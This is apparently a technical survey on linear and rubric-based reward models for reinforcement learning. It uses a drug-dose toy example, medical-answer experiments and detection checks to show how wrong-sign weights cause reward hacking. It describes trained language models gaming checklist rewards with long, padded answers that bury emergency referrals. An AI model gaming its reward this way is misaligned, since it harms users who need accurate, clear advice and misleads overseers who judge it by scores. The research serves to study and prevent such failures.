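d/dλ E_λ[r] = Cov(r̂ + (r − r̂), r̂) = Var(r̂)

A variance is never negative, so the first small step raises the true reward unless all the weights are zero. This holds however nonlinear the true reward is, and even if some weights have the wrong sign. A weight with the wrong sign does harm when the policy's mix of outcomes differs from the one used to fit the weight.

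Both conditions matter. Suppose the reference policy spreads its doses evenly from 0 to 10. The least-squares weight for those doses is −1.79, and the true reward starts to rise at a rate of 26.8 points per unit of λ, because smaller doses mean fewer overdoses. If the weight were fitted to doses from 0 to 8 instead, it would be +1, and the true reward would start to fall at a rate of 14.9. A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't guarantee an initial rise even when the comparisons cover the same doses as the reference policy. With error-free comparisons, it gives a weight of +0.013, and the true reward falls from the first step at a rate of about 0.19.

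### How a rare overdose takes over

A small example shows how an early improvement can turn into harm. The reference policy gives 0, 4 or 8 units with probability 0.33 each, and 10 units with probability 0.01. The true rewards are 0, 4, 8 and −20, respectively. Least squares gives dose a weight of about +0.84, which is sensible because 99% of the doses are in the range where more is better. Multiplying each probability by exp(λ·dose) and rescaling gives the results below. Using 0.84 times the dose in the exponent would only rescale λ.

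| λ | Chance of 8 units | Chance of 10 units | Average dose | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1% | 4.06 | 3.76 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 7% | 7.58 | 5.58 |
| 1 | 80% | 18% | 8.30 | 2.89 |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | 9.25 | −9.45 |

At first the policy mostly replaces doses of 0 and 4 units with doses of 8, which raises the true reward. But it also multiplies the chance of 10 units relative to 8 by exp(2λ). The 10-unit overdose starts out 1/33 as likely as the safe 8-unit dose and becomes equally likely when λ is about 1.75. The true reward peaks at 5.69 when λ is about 0.39, and falls below its starting value when λ exceeds about 0.89. The fitted reward rises throughout because the average dose does.

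By the covariance formula, a line refitted to the policy's outcomes at the peak would be flat. Refitting at λ = 1 would give a weight of about −9.4. The original weight of +0.84 was correct for the reference policy's outcomes but has the wrong sign at λ = 1, even though the reward model and the patients are unchanged.

Tests on the reference policy's outcomes would give little warning. The fitted line is within one point of the true reward for 99% of those outcomes and correctly ranks about 97% of pairs with different doses, but it is off by 29 points for the overdose. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that a small average error on reference data doesn't by itself guarantee a good trained policy, because exponential weighting can amplify errors where the reward is high.

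*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by this pattern. The fitted reward must correlate positively with the true reward on a base policy's behaviour, but the optimised policy must earn less true reward than the base policy. In the dose example, the correlation is 0.69 and the policy meets this definition at λ = 1. A least-squares fit to the base policy's outcomes always passes the correlation test unless its weights are all zero, so passing doesn't help predict what will happen at large λ.

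*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) compared the stated and true rewards in simulated environments, using 30 runs for each policy. The two were positively correlated in three of the four environments, and reward hacking occurred even where the correlation was significant. The correlation was lower after training than early on, but still high.

### The rise and fall in language models

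Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall in GPT-3 language models. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the true score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising.

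They used two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in true reward was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are numbers fitted to each setup. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting point at twice that distance. They had chosen this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

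Best-of-n sampling does the same in the dose example. With a positive weight, it keeps the largest dose drawn. The average true reward rises from 3.76 for a single draw to 6.11 for the best of five, then drops to 2.90 for the best of 20 and −3.06 for the best of 50. It drops because an overdose that occurs once in a hundred draws is rare in a batch of five but appears in about 40% of batches of 50.

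This resemblance is not evidence that linearity caused the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Their reward models were neural networks that learned their own features from the text, so they could represent a threshold if it was evident in the data. True scores can rise and then fall with almost any imperfect reward model if optimisation favours the outcomes the model overrates. In their experiments, more training data and larger reward models improved true scores, whereas more data of the same kind doesn't help a linear model if a straight line can't represent the safe dose.

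Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the true reward can change as optimisation increases: it can keep improving, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. If the reward is a least-squares fit to the reference policy's outcomes, the first-step result rules out a fall at the start. They state a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases. This is correct if the true reward rises once and then falls once as the score increases, as in the dose example, but it is not true in general. Suppose four outcomes have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1. If each outcome is sufficiently rarer than the one before, reweighting moves the policy through them in turn, and the true reward rises, falls and rises again.

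In one experiment, the fitted and true rewards agreed except on the top-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5% of 60,000 answers, picking the highest-scoring answer did worse than a softer selection rule once there were about 50 answers to choose from. The softer rule earned about 10% more true reward.

The usual explanation for the later fall, given in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, is that strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score is unreliable. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, accepts that this is one cause but objects to treating distance from the starting policy as the general one. A reward model can be badly wrong near the starting policy, and its scores can stay accurate far away in some directions.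 Errors do harm when they make optimisation prefer the wrong outcomes, so if every score is too high by the same amount, the error is harmless at any distance.

The dose example supports Wahi. With a negative weight, the policy could move just as far from its starting point without producing more overdoses.

### Which reward errors do harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on training. An error is any outcome whose learned reward differs from its true reward. The classification applies to policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in small steps towards higher average reward and are the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning.

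In the simplest case they analyse, each outcome y has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the outcome more likely. The logit changes at the rate

π(y) · (r̂(y) − average r̂)

where π(y) is the current probability of y and the average is over the current policy. An outcome therefore gains only if it scores above average, and a rare outcome gains slowly however high its score. From this they derive three groups of errors:

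- *Harmful* errors give a bad outcome a higher learned reward than the best one, so that training ends up in the wrong place. Giving a bad but common outcome a middling reward can also do harm, by holding training up for a long time.
- *Benign* errors concern outcomes that score below the initial average, which generally don't attract probability anyway, or outcomes that are very unlikely at the start.
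- *Beneficial* errors give a low reward to a mediocre outcome that the policy would otherwise settle on before finding a better one.

Surprisingly, some reward errors can speed up training. In their simulations, the best outcome was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the others −1. When trained on these true rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre outcome and stalled there. When the researchers falsely scored the mediocre outcome at −1, the policy learned to produce the best one without stalling. They prove that this error can prevent an arbitrarily long delay if the best outcome is rare enough at the start.

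By this classification the overrated overdose looks harmful, because the learned reward ranks it above the safe dose, but its starting probability is only 1%. If each dose has its own logit and the learned reward is simply the dose, the logit for 8 units starts to grow at 0.33 × (8 − 4.06) = 1.30, and the logit for 10 units at 0.01 × (10 − 4.06) = 0.06. The policy moves towards the safe dose first and the overdose later. The guarantee for unlikely outcomes covers a fixed length of training, and the starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that is benign in a short run can become harmful if training continues.

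A policy with fewer adjustable parts may give less time. If its only adjustable number multiplies the dose, any value that makes 8 units more likely than 4 also makes 10 more likely than 8, so the policy has to follow the path in the table above. The theory covers linear policies of this general kind with exact updates and a single input, so it greatly simplifies real language models.

Shang and colleagues tested whether the classification helps to choose a reward model. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. They changed the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes in which every worse answer still scored below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.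 Knowing which kinds of error do harm is evidently still far from enough to predict how a given reward model will perform.

Another of their experiments compared two rewards for a language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward was linear with both signs right, and gave half a point for each constraint. The other gave one point only if the answer satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the half points could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, the model learned both constraints quickly with the half points and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so a difference in difficulty isn't enough to decide which reward to use.

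## What happens when a checklist is added up into a reward?

Adding up a checklist gives a linear reward model with one yes/no feature for each criterion. The sum can't express a requirement that several criteria all be met, so an answer that misses an essential criterion can make up the points by meeting easier ones. In a 2026 experiment on medical questions, a language model trained on such a sum met more of the checklist but did much worse on separate criteria that physicians had written. Regrouping the same checklist criteria recovered about a third of that loss. Gaps in the checklists probably also caused some of the loss.

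### From a checklist to a reward

A *rubric* is a checklist of criteria, each with a weight, by which a judge model scores an answer. Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, with a reference answer as a guide. A judge model then marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is

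r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where c is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 for one it doesn't. This is a linear reward model whose features are the judge's verdicts. Its designers usually write the weights instead of fitting them. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and the avoidance of a known pitfall 0.9. The designers therefore choose the signs, and the fitting errors that can reverse a sign don't arise.

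One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because rapid correction can cause harm. Suppose an answer applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly, interprets the base deficit and then recommends all 780. It meets criteria worth 2.0 of the 5.3 available points, for a reward of 0.38. An answer that only recommends 150 meets one essential criterion and gets 0.19.

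No choice of weights can make two criteria count only when both hold. In any weighted sum of criteria A and B,

r(both) − r(A only) = r(B only) − r(neither)

because meeting B adds the same amount whether or not the answer meets A. If an answer is worth 1 when both hold and 0 otherwise, the left side should be 1 and the right side 0. With equal weights, the requirement is a step in the number of criteria met, between one and two. The threshold is in a combination of features, since a single yes/no feature has only two values and one weight can always fit it. As with the drug, an extra feature would solve the problem, in this case one that equals 1 when both criteria hold.

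An answer that meets every criterion gets the top score whether the reward adds up the criteria or requires all of them. The two rewards differ in which partly correct answers they favour, and these are most of what a policy produces during training. For example, Shang and colleagues' language model could learn only the easier of two constraints when it earned half a point for each.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested having the judge read the whole checklist and give the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which produced the best results overall. They wrote that fixed weighted sums "can be brittle" and hard to tune but are easier to interpret and control, and they left the choice to practitioners. Their main medical test, HealthBench, contains 5,000 medical conversations and also scores answers with weighted checklists, so a policy that learned to collect checklist points at the expense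 of everything else could still do well on it.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) looked for this problem by scoring each medical policy on coverage and appropriateness. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's question-specific checklists, which resemble the training reward. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that played no part in training. These criteria check, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

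The researchers trained two small open language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on medical questions whose rubrics typically had 20 to 30 criteria. At each of 300 steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above their group's average. The researchers did each of the main runs with three random seeds and no KL penalty. One judge model supplied the training rewards, and another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures from 0 to 100. On answers that physicians had labelled, this second judge agreed with the physicians nearly as well as the physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

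Training on the weighted sum raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Much of the drop came early. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested them on 300 questions during training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8.

After training, the 4B model wrote answers about four times as long. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that a referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. Judges that compared pairs of answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna, from another developer, in 94%.

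### What the controls rule out

The table gives the 4B results for medicine, averaged over three seeds except for the untrained model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
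| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric, the proposed method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control doesn't entirely rule out length as a cause. But the answers produced with the grouped criteria were much longer than those under the halved limit and still scored nearly eight points higher, so length can't be the whole explanation.

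Every judge recorded a fall, but its size varied. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the fall was only 8.2 points and the gain in coverage was much larger. GPT-5.6-luna gave lower scores throughout but ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness only when it was strong enough to keep the policy close to its starting point. With a penalty a quarter as strong, the policy trained on the weighted sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage, so it lost most of its gain in coverage and its answers were still bad.

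In the run with different weights, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, ignored formatting and duplicate items, and subtracted points for needless tests. This didn't help. It is only one alternative set of weights, but it shows that giving essential items more weight isn't a reliable fix.

They also fine-tuned the model directly on example answers from the collection that supplied the rubrics. Each example had the highest rubric score of six candidate answers. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, so the questions and rubrics alone didn't cause the fall.

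### Grouping the same criteria

In the most direct test of the weighted sum, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but sorted each checklist into a few groups and told the judge to pass a group only if every criterion in it was met. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and coverage rose slightly.

Their full method, *ProRubric*, has a language model sort each checklist once, before training, into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. In one example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The 32 criteria, with weights adding up to 233, become four groups: recognising the emergency (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The language model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. The first group fails, for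 instance, if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. If qᵢ is 1 when an answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, and Wₖ is the total weight of group k, the intended reward is

r = Σₖ Wₖ · (product of qᵢ over group k) / Σₖ Wₖ

The product is 1 only if every criterion in the group holds. Suppose a policy meets three criteria independently with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Raising one of the 0.9s to 1.0 increases the chance of meeting all three by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, while raising the 0.2 to 0.3 increases it by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. In an equally weighted sum, both improvements would increase the expected reward by the same amount.

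The evidence for strict grouping is weaker than the evidence for moving away from the plain sum. ProRubric scored 36.8 on appropriateness with the 4B model and 45.8 with the 8B model. A single overall rating, the alternative that Gunjal and colleagues had tested, did as well at 4B (36.7) and slightly better at 8B (47.6). Giving partial credit for each ProRubric group scored 36.3. The researchers therefore don't claim that all-or-nothing groups are the best rule. Under GPT-5.6-luna, the plain grouping scored slightly higher than ProRubric (22.4 against 20.3).

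The untrained model still scored higher on appropriateness than any medical model trained on these rewards. The researchers describe its answers as conservative, and its low coverage means it leaves out much of what the checklists require. ProRubric still adds up its groups, so extra material in one group can offset a failure in another, and the model trained with it wrote answers three times as long as the untrained model's. Combining ProRubric with the weaker KL penalty gave 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, a better balance than the weighted sum reached at any penalty tested.

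### Editing answers before training

The researchers could see part of the problem before training anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, made one kind of edit at a time, and measured how each reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
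| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could gain far more by mentioning an item than it lost by leaving out its most important advice. Grouping removed the gain from empty mentions, and the failure clauses penalized needless tests.

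But deleting the key recommendation lowered the score only slightly under all three rewards, even though missed decisions are the main reason for grouping. This may be because a group that already fails can't lose any more points. An all-or-nothing reward is flat below its threshold, so an answer that misses one requirement gets the same score as an answer that misses them all. This became a problem when everything was merged into a single ProRubric group. In about two thirds of the sets of eight answers, every answer received the same reward, so the policy could learn nothing from those sets.

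### Is the sum at fault, or the checklist?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found the same reversal earlier in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* and attributed it to what the rubrics leave out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. In the medical run with their stronger training judge, a panel of three leading models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when judging without it. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

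In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% covered correctness or things to avoid. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of criteria the policy met for containing something rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on correctness and things to avoid fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues say this evidence is correlational, and they had only one training run for each setup.

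One result from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports the researchers' explanation. When they added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, the weighted sum's appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2. That is nearly as much as grouping achieved, even though the reward was still a plain sum. The researchers don't count this as part of their method because the new criterion is so close to what the physicians' criteria check. With the same criterion added, ProRubric reached 43.1 and the single overall rating reached 44.1. Both causes therefore seem real, and fixing both seems to help more than fixing either alone.

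Mahmoud and colleagues also found a practical weakness in grouping. They examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion that the whole panel rejected. In 32.9% of them, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. Grouping depends on the judge enforcing such requirements. Their weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, made about seven times as many wrong acceptances as the stronger one, so a strict group may be much less strict in practice with a weak judge.

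### Science, dialogue and writing

The weighted sum did less harm outside medicine, and it helped in writing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared subjects by scoring 200 answers in each on four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material. The table shows how the 4B model's score changed with training.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
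|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, a single overall rating against the unchanged checklist did about as well as ProRubric. In science, neither that rating nor plain grouping recovered more than 3.2 points, so ProRubric's rewritten descriptions seem to matter there. Science criteria often require a derivation, and mentioning a term usually earned nothing, but the policy could still gain by adding correct material that nobody had requested. When the judges compared whole science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always preferred the policy trained on the weighted sum, but GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model.

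The researchers can't fully explain the differences between subjects, because the rubrics also differed. The science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, some with negative weights, while the others had about 30, all with positive weights. A weighted sum may be the right reward for some tasks. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions where the goal is broad coverage, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1.

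### Gates on essential criteria

Another way to stop easy points from making up for a serious failure is to add up the criteria and then multiply by a gate. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use

r = m · (w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ)

where each score s is between 0 and 1. The gate m is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria earn only partial credit, and 1 otherwise. They trained a model that answers questions about images on three data sets. Its average over 15 benchmarks was 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 when the reward checked only the final answer. Yu and colleagues also changed how they checked and rescaled the criteria, so these gains don't show how much the gate contributed.

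Gates can give good answers a score of 0 along with bad ones. In the bicarbonate example, the answer that recommends all 780 milliequivalents would now correctly score 0. But the answer that recommends only the safe dose would score 0 too, because the rubric also lists applying the formula as essential.

Other designs limit the gate to particular failures. *V-Rubrics* (2026) gives partial credit for criteria, but a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the answer and the checklist. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, divides the rubric into dimensions. Breaking a non-negotiable rule gives its whole dimension a penalty score, but the final reward is a weighted average, so the other dimensions can partly offset the penalty.

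### Dependency graphs

Some criteria matter only if another one holds. An answer shouldn't get much credit for using evidence, for example, if its facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, had a language model draw a graph of such dependencies for each rubric. If pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, the adjusted score is

qᵢ = pᵢ · product over prerequisites j of (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)·λ)

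where λ is the share of credit that remains when the prerequisite fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without it. The reward is then the weighted sum of the adjusted scores. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence but only 0.1 for factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite. The adjusted score for evidence is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25. Setting every λ to 1 gives back the ordinary weighted sum.

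Lv and colleagues trained two language models and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. The table gives the average scores.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates from the same graph | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Graph with partial credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gates did worse than the plain sum. Lv and colleagues attribute this to errors by the judge, since one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes all the credit that depends on it. On the medical task, a graph with randomly rearranged connections also did slightly worse than the sum, so the dependencies have to be correct.

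They also wrote each prerequisite into the wording of the criterion that depends on it and used an ordinary weighted sum. This raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the graph. A designer can therefore build part of the missing threshold into the features and keep the reward linear.

These benchmarks score answers with rubrics, so they may miss the kind of damage that the physicians' criteria revealed. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs, people preferred the graph-trained policy's answer to the sum-trained policy's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties, but they didn't compare either policy with the untrained model. The method also assumes that meeting a prerequisite never hurts, so it can't represent a feature that is good only up to a point.

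### Clipping the scores

A weighted sum can also go wrong because the judge's scores have different ranges for different criteria. Instead of a yes or no, some systems use the judge's confidence, measured as the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that a criterion's effective weight is then its written weight times the average gap between the judge's scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. A criterion that is easy to judge can therefore count for much more than its written weight.

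Suppose answer A gets scores of 5, 5 and −5 on three criteria, and answer B gets −5, −5 and 20. A meets two criteria and B only one, but B has the higher total, 10 against 5. Fan and colleagues' method splits all the scores for a question into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and clips every score to lie between the two medians. Here the medians are −5 and 5, so B's 20 becomes 5 and its total falls to −5, below A's unchanged total of 5.

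Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with three versions of the reward. The untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench. Training on the raw scores raised this to 45.8, converting them to probabilities gave 48.5, and clipping gave 52.2.

Clipping makes the reward for each criterion level off at both ends, so it handles thresholds in single features. The clipped scores still go into a weighted sum, so how much one criterion adds to the reward doesn't depend on whether another is met. In their ranking tests, Fan and colleagues define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, so missing the safe dose is no worse than missing any other item on the list.

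*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also keeps the weighted sum, but randomly drops some criteria at each training step, dropping the same ones for every answer to a question. A policy then can't rely on a fixed template to collect points, though meeting easy criteria can still make up for failing an essential one whenever both are kept.

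## How can a wrong sign be detected?

A reward model with a wrong sign can still predict people's judgements well, so held-out accuracy, the usual test, often doesn't reveal the error. Refitting the model on different data to see whether the weights change is more helpful, as is asking people new questions about one feature at a time. Neither a plot nor a refit can reveal a threshold outside the data. A surprising sign can also have causes other than thresholds.

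### Why good predictions are not enough

Held-out judgements usually come from the same collection as the training data, so they have the same gaps. If every dose in the drug example is between 0 and 8 units, a positive weight predicts every held-out comparison correctly, but a system that can give 10 units will still do so.

If the data do include overdoses, a single accuracy figure can hide where the errors are. For error-free comparisons of doses between 0 and 10, a positive weight is right 66% of the time. It is right on every pair below the limit and wrong on every pair with one dose on each side of it. Measuring accuracy separately for each region would show this.

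*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), an early systematic study, found the same problem in simulated robots. The researchers trained neural network reward models on 52,326 comparisons, whose answers they computed from a known true reward. They then trained one policy on each learned reward and another on the true reward.

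| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot's error is similar to learning the wrong direction of a feature. The true reward peaks when the spoon is at the patient's mouth. In nearly all the training data, the spoon approached from the front, where moving further forward is better. The network learned to reward a low signed distance to the mouth instead of a low absolute distance. The learned effect therefore has the wrong sign past the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

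A neural network can represent an absolute distance, so linearity doesn't explain this failure. The data provided little signal for learning that distance. Removing irrelevant features from the input greatly improved the reaching robot but didn't help the feeding robot, because the distance to the mouth is a relevant feature.

More accurate models weren't reliably better. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the preferences, some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% did worse than models with 98.5% that had trained on less data. They also measured the distance between reward functions with EPIC, whose result depends on the behaviour it is computed on. Rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean preferences on the behaviour used for reward learning, but further from it on the behaviour that occurred during policy training.

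Later work on language models found that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how well its policy performs. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the others as learned rewards. The rank correlation between a learned reward's accuracy and its policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Rewards with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

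How well accuracy predicted performance also depended on the test pairs. Comparing very good answers with middling ones worked best for reinforcement learning, while comparing middling answers with poor ones worked better for best-of-n sampling, which changes the policy less. This suggests testing a reward model on the kind of outcomes its policy will produce. However, Wen and colleagues created errors by reversing labels, so their correlations don't show how well accuracy detects a missing threshold.

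### Two other measures of a learned reward

Robotics researchers often test linear rewards in simulation, where they know the true weights. One common measure is *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Another is the true reward the robot earns in the training task when it follows the learned weights.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, proved that alignment and performance in the training task can both be arbitrarily bad guides. Unless the alignment is exactly 1, the loss of true reward can be unlimited. A robot can also do well in the training task and arbitrarily badly in another task with the same features.

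In their example, a vehicle has to trade off a short path against a smooth one, and the user weights the two equally, at 0.5 each. Estimates of (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98 with the user's weights. In one task, the first estimate leads to a reward of −5.92 and the second to −6.36, where the best possible is −5.84. With a different destination, the second leads to the best possible reward, −3.39, and the first to −3.56.

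The problem also affected randomly generated versions of three planning problems, as well as constructed cases. Across these random versions, the correlation between alignment and true reward averaged only 0.41 to 0.45. The correlation between reward in training and reward in a different test task averaged 0.44, 0.48 and 0.80 for the three problems.

All the weights in these experiments were positive, so even a reward with every sign right can lead to poor behaviour. Wilde and Alonso-Mora did not test wrong signs, but alignment can be high even when a sign is wrong. If the true weights are (1, 0.1) and the learned weights are (1, −0.1), the alignment is again 0.98. When the true reward isn't linear, there are no true weights to compare with the learned ones.

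### Plotting the errors

Anyone can read the signs of a linear model's weights, which is an advantage over a neural network. *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?* (Kennedy, 2005) suggests treating the sign of an important weight as a test of the whole model. If the sign is significantly different from what theory predicts, something is wrong with the data, the model or the theory. The test requires an expected direction for each feature, preferably written down before fitting. No single direction is right for a drug dose, so the designer needs other checks. Kennedy recommends graphs, refits on subsets of the data and predictions of new data.

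The easiest check is to plot the errors against each feature. If people score doses from 0 to 10, the fitted line has a slope of −1.79. The error (the true score minus the fitted score) is −8.2 at a dose of 0, rises steadily to +14.2 at 8 units, and then drops to −13.8 just above the limit. The plot shows that extra units do not all do the same harm.

A researcher can group the pairs and compare predicted with actual choices, even though comparisons don't give a separate error for each outcome. With error-free comparisons, the model gives the higher dose a 50 to 53% chance of being chosen in every pair. People always choose it when both doses are below the limit and never choose it when only the lower dose is.

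A plot of the errors can't reveal a wrong sign when the line fits the data exactly. The errors are all zero for doses from 0 to 8 and for the three drivers, even though the weight on smooth braking has the wrong sign. Plots against single features can also miss a threshold that depends on a combination of features. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it meets two criteria and 0 otherwise, and the four combinations are equally common. The best linear fit is too low by 0.25 when the answer meets both or neither, and too high by 0.25 when it meets one. For each criterion, the average error is zero both for answers that meet it and for answers that don't. A plot of the errors against the number of criteria met shows the problem.

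### Refitting on part of the data

Another check is to split the data at the middle of a feature's range, fit the model separately to each half, and compare the signs. The table shows the results of this check on scores for evenly spread doses.

| Doses in the data | Weight from all doses | Weight from lower half | Weight from upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0 to 8.3 | +0.29 | +1.00 | −1.73 |
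| 0 to 10 | −1.79 | +1.00 | −7.42 |

The middle row is the most useful. The weight from all the doses is positive and looks reasonable, but the weight from the upper half reveals a problem at high doses. The check also works for the error-free comparisons of doses from 0 to 10, where the overall weight is slightly positive and the upper-half weight is negative. However, it can only use pairs with both doses in the same half, so it loses half the data.

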